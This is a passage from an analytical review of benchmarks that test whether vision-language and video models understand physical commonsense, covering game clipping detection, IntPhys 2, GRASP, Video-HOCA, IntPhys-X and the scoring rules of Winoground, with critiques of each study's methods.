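That is about four false alarms for every real glitch. GPT-4.1's most common false alarm was clipping, the game developers' term for solid objects passing through each other. It accounted for 27 of the 61 false alarms, according to a tally by another OpenAI model. GPT-4.1 evidently had the concept of clipping but couldn't reliably tell whether it had occurred.

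### Touching or passing through

To examine clipping more closely, Taesiri and colleagues placed a human figure in the centre of a scene and moved a cube, a sphere, a flat panel or a second figure towards it in steps until the two overlapped completely. They tested sixteen models on 686 of these images. GPT-4.1 did best with 87.8%, while GPT-4o scored 82.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.2%. Two smaller versions of GPT-4.1 both scored 66.9%, possibly because each gave the same answer for almost every image. If so, a model could score roughly 66.9% on this test without using the images.

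Even GPT-4.1 consistently failed when the objects overlapped only slightly, and solidity matters most at this boundary between touching and overlapping. The model could tell a cube across the room from one buried in someone's chest, but those cases are easy to separate by how close together the objects look on the screen.

Celemin, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating VLMs for Autonomous Agent-Driven Geometry Clipping Detection in Video Game QA*, tested newer models at this boundary. A program at Sony explored a level of a shooting game while the researchers randomly switched off collisions for some objects, which let other objects pass through them. The game engine marked where objects intersected, which gave 516 frames with clipping and 2,420 without. From the frames without clipping, the researchers selected 500 easy ones, such as the character standing in the open, 500 hard ones,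 such as the character close to a wall or partly hidden, and 500 at random.

They report accuracy on balanced sets of 500 clipping frames and 500 normal ones. Because accuracy on such a set is the average of the share of clipping frames flagged (the recall) and the share of normal frames passed, the rate of false alarms follows from their figures:

$$\text{false alarms} = 1 + \text{recall} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

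The table shows how often each model flagged a frame when asked to report any visual glitch:

| Model | Clipping frames flagged (%) | Easy normal frames flagged (%) | Random normal frames flagged (%) | Hard normal frames flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 82.0 | 12.0 | 38.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | 13.2 | 42.8 | 63.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 68.2 | 6.6 | 33.4 | 56.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84.4 | 30.4 | 49.0 | 68.0 |
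| Gemma 4 31B | 86.0 | 33.6 | 64.0 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 65.8 | 13.8 | 44.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-5.5 flagged 74.0% of the frames in which something passed through something else, and 63.2% of the hard frames in which nothing did. Its accuracy on the hard set was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Gemini scored highest, at 60.7%. Celemin and colleagues suspect that the models treat closeness on the screen as evidence of intersection because they can't judge depth well enough to tell the two apart. This would also explain why GPT-4.1 missed slight overlaps in the earlier test, if it required objects to appear closer together before reporting a clip.

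Asking GPT-5.5 specifically about intersecting geometry made it flag fewer frames but did not make it more accurate. It flagged only 53.8% of the clipping frames. On the random set, its false alarms also fell, from 42.8% to about 22%, and its accuracy stayed at about 66%. This supports the real-gap view because it suggests that the problem was not simply a vague question.

The study can't establish a gap between models and people, however, because no people took the test. The researchers chose the hard frames partly because they might confuse a human reviewer, and they acknowledge that many frames are difficult to judge without seeing the motion before and after them. All the frames also come from one level of one game.

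### Badly placed products

Image generators produce their own impossible scenes. In *SPR-128K*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) cut medicine packages out of product photographs and had a generator paint new surroundings. The generator often left a package floating above the surface, gave it the wrong shadow, changed its shape or added things that didn't belong. Each of the 468 test questions shows the original package and four generated pictures, and the model being tested must list the acceptable pictures or answer that there are none. An answer counts as correct if every picture it lists is acceptable, even if it leaves out other acceptable ones.

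GPT-5.2 scored highest among the general-purpose models, with 50.0% overall and 53.4% on questions about placement, which include the floating packages. Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.0% and 37.3%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually lowered scores. GPT-5.2 fell to 43.0% overall and 33.9% on placement, although GPT-4o rose from 18.6% to 34.6% overall. A model with only two billion parameters reached 59.8% after training on the task, but Hu and colleagues note that it remained relatively weak on placement and shadows.

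These scores are harder to interpret than those from the two-view test. Human reviewers wrote the answer key, but Hu and colleagues don't report how well other people would do on the same questions. The key also reflects an online shop's requirements. An extra vase beside the package makes a picture unacceptable, even though the scene is physically possible. A model can therefore lose marks without making any mistake about physics.

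### Editing traces and odd styles

All these pictures were made artificially, which could distort the scores in two ways. Editing traces, such as a visible seam, would make a model's score too high, so they can't explain why models do badly. But an artificial look might distract a model or lead it to treat strange things as normal. Its score would then be too low, and the failures would not be due only to missing knowledge.

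Khangaonkar and colleagues tested in three ways whether GPT-5 was relying on editing traces to find the inconsistent object. First, they erased an object and pasted the same view of it back into place, which left traces but no inconsistency. GPT-5 picked that object 15.1% of the time, about the same as on unaltered pictures. Second, they did the same to every other object in the scene, so that traces no longer singled out the inconsistent one. GPT-5's score fell only from 34.2% to 30.2%. Third, they enlarged the erased rectangle to make the traces more obvious. GPT-5 scored 34.0% when the rectangle was enlarged by 25% and 43.3% when it was enlarged by 50%. The researchers give the normal enlargement as 20% in one place and 5% in another, but both are below the 25% that barely changed the score.

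In the first control, an object pasted back into its own place still matches the light and shadows around it, so the control misses the mismatches that an object from another view may introduce. A larger problem is that Khangaonkar and colleagues report these controls only for models. If people noticed seams or mismatched shadows that the models missed, part of the human score of 84.8% came from spotting the edit instead of comparing angles, and the gap in spatial knowledge is smaller than it looks.

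Traces of editing matter more once a model has trained on edited pictures. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, a trained model's score for naming the type of violation fell from 64.0% to 40.8% when the violations in the test pictures were created by a different method. Qwen3-VL 4B's jump to 69.2% may also reflect such traces, because its training and test pairs came from the same cut-and-paste program. *Geometric Inconsistency Localization in Multi-View Image Sets* (2026) proposes training on objects that look deformed but have the same deformation in every view. A model will wrongly flag these objects if it reacts to odd shapes instead of comparing geometry between views.

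To check whether the rendered rooms were the problem, Khangaonkar and colleagues made some 39,000 pairs from real footage of parks, malls, gyms and other places. The models did much better on these, with GPT-5 scoring 52.4% and Qwen3-VL 8B 57.7%, against a chance level of 18.4%. The researchers attribute this to there being fewer objects in each scene, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-5 still got only 37.0% on the rendered pairs with the fewest lettered objects, between five and ten. Real images may be easier for the models, or the automatically drawn outlines in this set may have left clearer seams. Without a human score on this set, nobody can tell how much of the original 50-point gap would remain.

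Style affected some answers about games more directly. Several of the weaker models tested on GlitchBench said the problem with the image was that it was computer-generated. Taesiri and colleagues treat this as a failure to reason about the content, but it is also a fair answer to "What is wrong with this image?" if the image is supposed to be a photograph. GPT-4V correctly found nothing wrong in 91.6% of its answers about ordinary game screenshots, so game graphics alone seldom led it to report a fault. The objection about style is weakest against Celemin and colleagues' test, because its clipping and normal frames come from the same game and share the same graphics.

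## The case for a real gap: video

Supporters of the real-gap view put more weight on video than on still pictures, because most violations of physical commonsense are events. A photograph of a mug in mid-air could show one that someone has just dropped, whereas a video of the mug staying there shows something impossible. Permanence, unchanging shape and continuity all concern how an object behaves over time, so no single photograph can violate them. A video can also show a whole mug sinking into a tabletop, which rules out the possibility that half a mug was glued there. Video also supplies the motion missing from the single frames in Celemin and colleagues' clipping test.

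In 2024 and 2025, multimodal language models scored close to chance at judging whether such videos were physically plausible. The best models of late 2026 score much higher, but still well below people.

### Four videos from one scene

Bordes and colleagues made the 1,416 videos of IntPhys 2 with a game engine and released them in 2025. Each lasts about ten seconds. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path. The versions of this scene differ in whether a brick lies in the way and whether the ball rolls straight on or changes course.

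| | Ball rolls straight on | Ball changes course |
|---|---|---|
| Clear path | Possible | Impossible |
| Brick in the way | Impossible | Possible |

Suppose a model calls every video with a brick impossible and every other video possible. It correctly rejects the ball that passes through the brick, but it also rejects the ball that bounces off it and accepts the ball that swerves on a clear path. It gets two of the four videos right. A model that calls every sudden swerve impossible also gets two right. To score above the 50% chance level, a model has to combine what is on the path with what the ball does.

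This arrangement makes most single frames useless as evidence, because a frame showing a brick, or the ball on either course, could come from a possible or an impossible video. A single frame could still reveal the answer if it showed both the brick and the ball's final position. In practice, single frames seem to carry little of the information. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on the activations of video models lost between 16 and 61 percentage points on IntPhys 2 when given one frame instead of the whole clip.

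Every scene also hides something for part of the video, either behind another object or by turning the camera away and back. As with the screen in the infant experiments, a viewer often doesn't see the rule break and has to infer it from what was there before and afterwards. Bordes and colleagues designed the scenes this way to make the test depend more on short-term memory than earlier benchmarks did.

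The scenes cover permanence, unchanging shape, continuity and solidity, but not support. The researchers divided the videos into three sets:

- The debug set has 60 videos of five scenes. It includes three near-identical versions of each video, which differ only in details such as drifting clouds, to check whether a model's answers depend on them.
- The main set has 1,012 videos of 253 scenes. The easy scenes have plain surroundings and colourful shapes, the medium ones have more varied backgrounds, and the hard ones have realistic objects in complex settings.
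- The held-out set has 344 videos of 86 scenes. They resemble the hard scenes, always have a moving camera and include distracting objects. The researchers keep the answers private.

### Scores close to guessing

Bordes and colleagues told the models that the videos came from a simulator and asked whether the events were plausible. The table shows the percentage of videos that each model judged correctly, along with the majority verdict of three people:

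| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Main set overall | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 51.0 | 53.3 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 49.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7 | 53.0 | 52.7 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4o | 57.7 | 54.8 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.4 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | 96.2 | 97.8 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 92.4 |

Even these scores flatter the models. The researchers ran most of them about a dozen times with different prompts and numbers of frames, and reported the best run for each column of the main set. If a model simply guessed in 12 independent runs on 1,012 videos, its best run would average about

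$$50 + 1.63 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1012}} \approx 52.6\%$$

where 1.63 is the number of standard deviations by which the best of 12 random results typically exceeds the mean. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than that. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash was clearly above it, and its 64.4% on the easy scenes is also more than luck would explain. On the held-out set, which each model took only once, Gemini 2.5 Flash was again the only one of the four to score above the range that guessing would usually produce. Predictive video models did little better. The best of them, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5% on the main set.

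The gap between models and people is large for all four principles. In each cell below, the first figure is for a fixed camera and the second for a moving one:

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | 59.6 / 58.8 | 64.4 / 58.8 | 100.0 / 99.3 |
| Unchanging shape | 58.7 / 59.6 | 59.6 / 64.0 | 97.1 / 90.4 |
| Continuity | 54.8 / 57.4 | 54.8 / 55.1 | 99.0 / 94.4 |
| Solidity | 56.7 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 56.4 | 96.2 / 95.2 |

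No multimodal language model exceeded 57% on solidity with either kind of camera, while people scored at least 95%. Judging by the percentages, there were 104 solidity videos with a fixed camera and 188 with a moving one. With so few videos, a model that guessed would often score as far above 50% as the models in the table did. All eight of GPT-4o's figures are also higher than its overall score of 53.8%, which is possible only because the researchers chose the best run separately for each cell. The table therefore gives no good evidence that any of these models could recognize a violation of solidity. It also doesn't show whether solidity is harder for them than permanence, on which Gemini 2.5 Flash did somewhat better.

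The realistic scenery in IntPhys 2 doesn't seem to explain the models' poor scores. The original IntPhys benchmark uses a few plain shapes and screens, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.4% on it, about the same as on IntPhys 2.

The original IntPhys has a flaw that would make scores too high. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that its impossible clips splice together two separately rendered videos. At the splice, the image's faint graininess changes by one or two grey levels out of 255. A detector that looked only for this change picked out the impossible clip in all but 12 of 6,480 pairs. V-JEPA had scored 98.3% on this benchmark, and the flaw may explain much of that score. On a repaired version, the best video model Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested scored 70.8%. On IntPhys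 2, all their video models scored within the range expected from guessing, so if that benchmark has a similar flaw, the models didn't benefit from it.

### Newer models on IntPhys 2

The best models no longer score near 50%. The Center for AI Safety runs frontier models itself for its AI Dashboard, which includes a test of intuitive physics, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Villar-Corrales and colleagues quote the dashboard's IntPhys 2 scores for two 2026 models, 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini-4 Argon. Both models judged one video at a time, which is harder than choosing the impossible video from a pair.

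GPT-6 Astra's score is more than 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but its error rate is still about six times the human rate if the score is for the main set, or three times if it is for the held-out set. Villar-Corrales and colleagues don't say which set the dashboard uses. It is probably the main set, because answers to the held-out videos can be scored only on the *Leaderboard* run by Meta FAIR, the Meta laboratory that built the benchmark. The main set's answers are public, so newer models may have been trained on them, but even then they would have scored well below people.

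### Recognizing objects before judging them

As with still pictures, a model may misjudge a video because it didn't perceive what happened, not because it lacks knowledge of physics. *GRASP* (Jassim, Holubar and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate these two causes with a two-level test.

Level 1 tests whether a model can match simple words to what it is shown. The videos show balls and cubes on a table. The questions cover the objects' shape, colour and order, whether a ball is moving and in which direction, and whether it is to the left or right of a barrier. Jassim and colleagues regard this level as necessary for the next. A model that can't tell which side of a barrier a ball is on has no basis for judging whether the ball could have got there.

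Level 2 has 16 tests based on infant experiments, each with 128 plausible and 128 implausible videos. The tests cover the five principles, along with gravity, inertia and collisions. In some tests, screens hide the crucial moment, so a model has to use the whole video. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore the quality of the simulation. It also names the thing to judge, such as "the final position of the ball", so a model can't fail just because it focused on the wrong object.

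Only two of the 16 tests involve solidity, and at least one of those also involves continuity. In that test, a ball rolls behind a screen and appears on the far side of a barrier. It might have passed through the barrier, violating solidity, or jumped past it, violating continuity. The video doesn't show which happened, but a viewer who knows both principles will reject it either way.

Jassim and colleagues tested seven versions of four models from 2023, including Video-LLaMA and Video-ChatGPT. All seven scored 50% or lower on Level 2, while people got about 80% right. The human score would have been higher without one test of inertia, in which participants couldn't see that a ball had bounced at the wrong angle.

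The models had already failed much of Level 1. When Jassim and colleagues asked open questions, the smaller version of Video-LLaMA named the right colour 93.2% of the time and the right shape 87.2% of the time. It gave the right direction of motion only 14.1% of the time, against 25% expected by chance, and the right side of the barrier 28.9% of the time, against 50%. Scores fell below chance because the researchers counted uninterpretable answers as wrong. No model did clearly better than chance on direction or position. The models could often tell what was on the table but not its position or direction, so their Level 2 scores are weak evidence about their knowledge of physics.

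To take vision out of the test, Jassim and colleagues gave some models written descriptions of the Level 2 events. The three versions of Video-LLaMA scored between 49.8% and 53.7%, so they failed even without having to interpret a video. GPT-4 scored 75.0% on the same descriptions. By 2024, a large language model could apply much of this knowledge to events described in words. For larger models, this narrows the question to whether they can apply what they know, such as that solid objects block each other, to what a video shows.

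### Errors made by video generators

Simulated balls and bricks look unlike most footage that models train on, which could explain some of the failures. *Video-HOCA* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), first released as HOCA-Bench, uses a more varied source, the mistakes of AI video generators. It collects 809 videos with physical errors from 15 generators, including Sora and Wan 2.1, and matches many of them with real clips of similar scenes. In one faulty video, coffee keeps pouring into a cup, but the level never rises.

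They divide the errors into two broad kinds. In an "ontological" error, something is wrong with an object itself, as when it changes shape or vanishes. In a "causal" error, normal objects interact with each other or their surroundings in an impossible way, for example by ignoring gravity or a collision. The models face four tasks, which demand progressively more detail:

1. Decide whether the video is physically plausible.
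2. Assign the error to one of nine categories, such as mechanics or optics.
3. Choose the correct description of the error from several similar ones.
4. Describe the error in their own words and explain what should have happened.

Liu and colleagues tested 20 models. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of them, with ontological errors before the slash and causal errors after it. People's scores combine both kinds:

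| | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible or not | 74.0 | 84.4 | 85.6 | – |
| Category of error | 19.5 / 33.1 | 50.2 / 60.9 | 47.7 / 65.2 | – |
| Choice of description | 59.3 / 57.1 | 85.6 / 80.9 | 90.2 / 85.7 | 96.0 |
| Explanation | 69.4 / 63.0 | 76.6 / 67.6 | 77.5 / 65.1 | 81.4 |

The plausibility scores are far above what the models of 2025 achieved on IntPhys 2, but they are also the easiest to get without any knowledge of physics. All the implausible videos came from generators and all the plausible ones from cameras, so a model could score well by recognizing generated footage. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that traces left by the generators may affect the results. IntPhys 2 avoids this problem because its possible and impossible videos come from the same engine.

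The low category scores are also weak evidence. Three annotators sorted a sample of the videos into the nine categories and agreed only moderately, so some of the model answers marked wrong may be reasonable alternatives.

Choosing or writing a description of the impossible event is a better test, because the look of generated footage doesn't reveal which event was impossible. The strongest models came fairly close to people on ontological errors. In written explanations, the best scored 78.5, against 81.4 for people, although another language model did the marking. On causal errors, no model scored above 67.6. Models averaged 69.4 in choosing the description of a causal error when a single frame was enough to reveal it, but 59.9 when they had to follow movement across frames. For ontological errors, the average fell by only 2.5 points. This fits the claim that models recognize odd-looking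 things more readily than impossible interactions between normal ones.

### Matching sound to sight

IntPhys-X, which Villar-Corrales and colleagues introduced in 2026, tests a different kind of physical knowledge by having models match sounds to videos. Given a video and two soundtracks, or a sound and two videos, the model must choose the one that came from the same event. For example, the sound of three drum strikes belongs with a video of three strikes, not two. The model needs both the sound and the pictures to answer, and random guessing would get half the items right.

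In the first part, the two options differ in one respect: the number of events, their timing, or an object's size, material or position. Most of these scenarios have both computer-generated and real examples. The table compares Gemini-4 Argon, the best of the multimodal language models tested, with people:

| | Gemini-4 Argon, generated (%) | People, generated (%) | Gemini-4 Argon, real (%) | People, real (%) |
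|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 55.8 | 98.7 | 78.2 | 99.3 |
| Timing | 55.2 | 95.0 | 76.2 | 94.5 |
| Size | 65.8 | 89.9 | 69.5 | 91.3 |
| Material | 58.5 | 96.6 | 79.0 | 93.5 |
| Position | 49.9 | 94.5 | – | – |

Gemini-4 Argon averages 65.3% and people average 94.8%. In every scenario that includes real recordings, the model scores higher on them than on generated pairs. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that it relies on memorized associations between familiar objects and their usual sounds, which help less when generated pairs differ only in the feature under test.

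In the second part, the model must learn from examples which sound stands for which action. In one scenario, a ball lies under one of three cups, sounds indicate how the cups move, and the model has to work out where everything ends up. Gemini-4 Argon scored 50.8%, no better than guessing, while people scored 84.4%. In another scenario, characters move around a grid, and counting the sounds is enough to find their final positions. The model scored 60.9% on this one, and 75.7% when the prompt hinted that counting was enough.

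IntPhys-X doesn't measure solidity, since nothing in it passes through anything else and a wrong option is usually an ordinary event with the wrong sound. A model could fail because it processes audio poorly, can't align sound with pictures, or receives too few frames. The results do show that a model can score about 75% on IntPhys 2 and still do badly on other questions about physical events, even when people find those questions easy. The three-cups task is closest in subject to the other benchmarks because it involves keeping track of a hidden object.

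### Physics or memory

On all these benchmarks, models did worse than people at judging physical events, whether the videos came from a game engine, a video generator or a camera. Models from late 2026 still do worse. The videos are therefore stronger evidence than the still pictures for the second premise of the argument for a real gap, that models often fail where people succeed. But an obvious objection to the third premise, that the failures have no other cause, is that a model may lose track of a video before any question of physics arises.

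Most models receive only a selection of a video's frames, so they can miss a short event that falls between two of them. Frame rate also matters to people. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues showed generated videos at two frames per second instead of 30, people's score for matching the timing of sounds fell from 95.0% to 72.1%. But when Bordes and colleagues gave models between 10 and 120 frames on IntPhys 2, most did worse as the number rose. For a scene like the ball and the brick, a few frames from before and after the crucial moment should be enough if the model can connect them.

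In a pilot with ten generated videos, Liu and colleagues found that a vision-language model noticed an error in only one when it judged the whole video directly. When a model described each frame separately and a language model combined the descriptions, they found the error in nine. The sample was very small, and the second method also reported errors that weren't there, but the direct judgments clearly missed information in the frames. One of Liu and colleagues' larger models also did about as well with the frames in random order as in the correct order, though it did worse on most tasks with only the middle frame. It seems to have used the frames more as a collection of pictures than as a sequence.

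Memory is not a complete explanation either. Objects stay hidden for shorter periods in the original IntPhys than in IntPhys 2, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same on both. Memory and physical knowledge are also hard to separate for permanence, because predicting that a hidden mug is still there requires keeping some record of it. They are easier to separate for solidity, since a model could retain both the brick and the ball's path and still not infer that the brick should have blocked the ball.

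Researchers could check whether poor memory explains a model's mistakes by asking it what happened in a video as well as whether it was possible. If the model reported that a ball came out on the far side of a brick without changing course, and still called the video possible, poor memory could not explain the mistake. Level 1 of GRASP comes close to this, but its videos are simpler than the ones used to test plausibility and separate from them, and its published results are for models from 2023. In IntPhys 2, Bordes and colleagues asked only whether the videos were possible.

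## The case that low scores come from the test

A model can fail an item because the scoring rule is strict, the picture is unclear or too coarse to show the relevant detail, or the question is worded misleadingly. If such failures are common, low scores are weak evidence of a real gap in ability. This objection is strongest for Winoground, where the scoring rule hides a modest ability in contrastive encoders, and weaker for impossible scenes, where models still score far below humans after changes to the prompts and frames.

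### A different scoring rule for Winoground

Zhu and colleagues were suspicious of the fact that otherwise capable models scored at or below chance on Winoground. They blame the group score, which requires both correct pairs to outscore both wrong ones. Their alternative, the group matching score, only compares the totals for the two possible ways of pairing the captions with the images:

$$\text{match} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ s_{11} + s_{22} > s_{12} + s_{21}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

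In the earlier example, the correct pairs total 0.90 + 0.70 = 1.60 and the wrong pairs total 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.40, so the item passes under the new rule even though it failed the group score. The model gave "a mug on a table" the higher score for both pictures, but the margin was 0.30 for the picture that caption describes and only 0.10 for the other. This suggests that the model's scores are at least somewhat sensitive to how the objects are arranged.

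Comparing totals removes this kind of bias. Suppose that each score is the sum of three parts: $a_i$, the model's general liking for image *i*, $b_j$, its general liking for caption *j*, and $m_{ij}$, how well it thinks the two fit together. Both totals contain $a_1 + a_2 + b_1 + b_2$, which cancels out, so the rule only depends on the fit:

$$m_{11} + m_{22} > m_{12} + m_{21}$$

Any item that passes the group score also passes this rule, so scores can only stay the same or rise. The chance level also rises, from 1/6 to 1/2, because there are only two ways to pair the captions with the images, and each is equally likely to score higher when the numbers are random.

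SigLIP-B16, the smaller of the two SigLIP encoders that Zhu and colleagues tested, scored 10.25 under the old rule and 67.00 under the new one. GPT-4.1 rose from 69.75 to 91.38, which they describe as the first result above the human score of 85.5.

Zhu and colleagues justify this comparison with a procedure called SimpleMatch. The model picks the pairing with the higher total, then trains on it until both pairs in it outscore the other two. If the pairing was correct, the model now passes the item under the original group score. Any score under the new rule can therefore become an equally high group score, and they take this to mean that the old rule missed much of the models' ability.

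### What remains after correcting for chance

The trouble with this argument is that SimpleMatch works for random numbers as well. By Zhu and colleagues' own calculation, it would raise a guessing model's expected group score from 1/6 to 1/2. The extra training makes the model more committed to its chosen pairing, but provides no evidence that the pairing is right. A fair comparison between the two rules has to allow for their different chance levels:

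$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

This gives 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect score. The table applies it to the results from Zhu and colleagues and to the human score from Thrush and colleagues:

| | Group score | Corrected (%) | Group matching score | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 | −11 | 60.00 | 20 |
| SmolVLM | 7.25 | −11 | 61.75 | 24 |
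| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 | −8 | 67.00 | 34 |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00 | −4 | 69.50 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 64 | 91.38 | 83 |
| People | 85.50 | 83 | – | – |

On this measure, GPT-4.1 is level with people instead of ahead of them, and even this comparison may be too favorable to it. Its corrected score rose from 64% to 83% when the rule changed, because the new rule counts many near misses as correct. People's corrected score might rise too, but Zhu and colleagues did not rescore people's answers. About 72% of GPT-4.1's failures counted as correct under the new rule. If the same share of people's failures did, people would score about 96%.

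The new rule also uses the fact that each caption belongs to exactly one image, which the crowdworkers weren't told. Like them, GPT-4.1 judged one pair at a time, but the rule then compares totals, so it can settle one answer by eliminating the other, which the crowdworkers couldn't do.

To test how much this information helps a contrastive encoder, Zhu and colleagues had SigLIP-B16 match captions and images within each item without requiring a one-to-one pairing. It got 62.0% right, compared with 67.0% when the pairing had to be one-to-one. Guessing would get about half right either way. The one-to-one requirement therefore adds only about five points, and most of the jump from 10.25 comes from no longer requiring four correct comparisons at once.

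The argument is partly right. SigLIP-B16 paired 268 of the 400 items correctly, while guessing would get about 200, give or take 10. So the model often has some information about which caption fits, even though its group score is below chance, but a general preference for one caption or image outweighs that information. Even so, its corrected score of 34% is far below people's 83%, and changing the scoring rule closes a little under half of the gap.

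Whether the new rule is fairer also depends on what the test is for. It suits a task that involves matching two captions to two images. But a model judging whether a single scene could exist has no second picture to cancel out its biases. If it tends to call everything possible, it will wrongly accept some impossible scenes, even if it could tell a possible picture from an impossible one when shown both.

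### Training a model on its own answers

Zhu and colleagues also propose test-time matching, which trains a model on the test's images and captions without using the answer key. It works in rounds:

1. The model picks a pairing for every item.
2. A program keeps the items on which the chosen pairing's total beats the other by at least a set margin. In SigLIP-B16's first round on Winoground, this was about 21% of them.
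3. The model trains on these pairings as if they were correct.
4. The program lowers the margin and starts again. After ten rounds, it has included all or nearly all of the items.

The method relies on the model being right more often when it is confident, so that the early rounds train it on mostly correct pairings. It raised SigLIP-B16's score under the new rule from 67.0 to 72.5, a gain of 22 items. Starting with no margin and raising it later gave no improvement, because the model trained on its mistakes along with its correct answers from the start.

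The results on WhatsUp, a benchmark of spatial relations, are more informative because changing the scoring rule can't raise scores there. Each item has one image and four captions, which differ in where they place one object relative to another, such as on, under, to the left or to the right. With only one image, the highest-scoring caption is the model's answer under both rules. Test-time matching raised CLIP's score from 30.58% to 56.8% on one part of the benchmark and from 30.88% to 49.94% on the other. Guessing would get 25% on each.

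These are real gains, but they come from training, so they don't show that CLIP could already do the task. For example, Zhu and colleagues rearranged WhatsUp into items with two images and two captions, like Winoground's. On one set of left-right items, CLIP chose the correct pairing 40.78% of the time, slightly less than guessing would, but after test-time matching it reached 95.87%. The pairings it was most confident about at the start must have been mostly right, because otherwise the same training would probably have taught it to swap left and right consistently.

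A likely explanation is that CLIP's image vectors already differed between the two arrangements but had little connection to the words "left" and "right". CLIP did better with "on" and "under", which are more relevant to tests of support. On those items it rose from 78.64% to 99.03%, although its original group score was only 3.88.

Test-time matching wasn't entirely independent of the answer key either. Zhu and colleagues recommend a starting margin that keeps 15% to 30% of the items. They sometimes went outside this range when that gave better results, including on the rearranged WhatsUp items, and they could only know which results were better by checking the answers.

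### Why Winoground is hard

Even with a fair scoring rule, an item can be difficult for reasons that have little to do with how its words or objects are arranged. Diwan and colleagues went through all 400 Winoground items and tagged six kinds that test something other than word order, or something in addition to it:

| Kind of item | Number | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Not a true rearrangement | 30 | The swap changes the meaning of a word or breaks up a set phrase, such as "banana split" |
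| Ambiguous | 46 | Taken alone, a caption fits both images or doesn't quite fit either |
| Visually difficult | 38 | A crucial detail is small, blurry or hard to separate from the background |
| Unusual image | 56 | At least one image is unrealistic or very odd |
| Unusual text | 50 | The wording is awkward, as in "the water rests below the sail" for a picture of a boat |
| Complex reasoning | 78 | The item requires skills such as counting, or knowledge such as that "chaud" is French for hot |

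Of the 400 items, 229 (57%) have at least one tag, and some have more than one. The items that aren't true rearrangements tend to be easier, and they were the only kind on which CLIP beat chance on all three measures.

The ambiguous items support Zhu and colleagues' complaint about the group score. Diwan and colleagues point out that even a perfect judge could fail some of these items when shown one image and one caption at a time, because the right answer is clear only when both options are present. A rule that compares whole pairings is fairer for these items. But CLIP did better on them than on the test as a whole, so they can't explain its low overall score.

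Low resolution explains some failures. On the 38 visually difficult items, CLIP's image and group scores were both zero. Most models at the time took small images as input, so a detail such as a person's eye colour might not have been visible. Still, leaving these items out would barely change CLIP's overall group score. In Diwan and colleagues' own run, CLIP passed 38 of the 400 items, a group score of 9.50. Without the visually difficult items, it would have passed 38 of 362, or 10.5.

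Diwan and colleagues also tried an easier task. They mixed all 800 images and 800 captions together and had models rank the images for each caption, and the captions for each image. This tests whether a model can find roughly the right picture before it has to tell two similar captions apart. The table shows how often the correct image was ranked first, or among the top two or ten, for a given caption:

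| | First (%) | Top two (%) | Top ten (%) | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32.9 | 54.4 | 81.3 | 9.50 |
| UNITER | 20.1 | 31.4 | 55.3 | 7.25 |
| LXMERT | 5.9 | 10.1 | 26.5 | 2.75 |

The group scores are all below 10, but the models differ greatly in how well they find the right picture. LXMERT, which had trained on only about 180,000 different images, often failed to connect a caption with the right scene, so its failures are little evidence of how it handles word order. CLIP usually came close to the right picture and mainly had trouble choosing between the two pictures in the same item.

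To find out whether the captions were too alike, Diwan and colleagues used software to paraphrase each one. One paraphrase of "a human viewing a cat on a screen" was "a person who looks at a cat on a screen". They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to separate the paraphrases of one caption from those of the other. The classifiers separated them perfectly in more than 80% of cases for LXMERT and UNITER but in only 3.5% for CLIP, though a more complex classifier had some success with CLIP.

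Including the paraphrases in the scoring hardly helped any model match captions with images. CLIP's group score rose from 9.50 to 9.75, UNITER's from 7.25 to 8.25 and LXMERT's from 2.75 to 3.25. Two of the models evidently distinguished the sentences well but still couldn't match them to the right images.

Training on the task didn't help much either. Diwan and colleagues used 300 of the items to train small classifiers to pick the correct match from the activations of UNITER and LXMERT. On the other 100 items, these classifiers did no better than similar ones trained on partly scrambled answers. The training set was small, and a more powerful method might still find a hidden ability, but this result gives no sign of one.

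Diwan and colleagues conclude that many of the failures are meaningful despite the test's flaws. The models also did badly on the 171 items without tags, and the main problem seems to be connecting language with vision, not understanding complex language. CLIP's results with left and right fit this conclusion, since they improved so much after a little training on matched images and captions. However, Diwan and colleagues tested models from 2021 or earlier, and later multimodal language models score far higher on the same items.

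### Impossible pictures with possible explanations

An impossible scene can be ambiguous in a way that Winoground's photographs usually aren't. A mug that seems to have sunk halfway into a table could be standing in a hole that fits it exactly. A model that calls the scene possible may have noticed everything in the picture and chosen this explanation, but its answer would still count as wrong.

Human scores help to show how common such cases are. In IntPhys 2, the majority verdict of three people was correct for 96.4% of the videos in the main set. Suppose that people judge every clear video correctly and guess on the unclear ones. If *u* is the share of unclear videos, then

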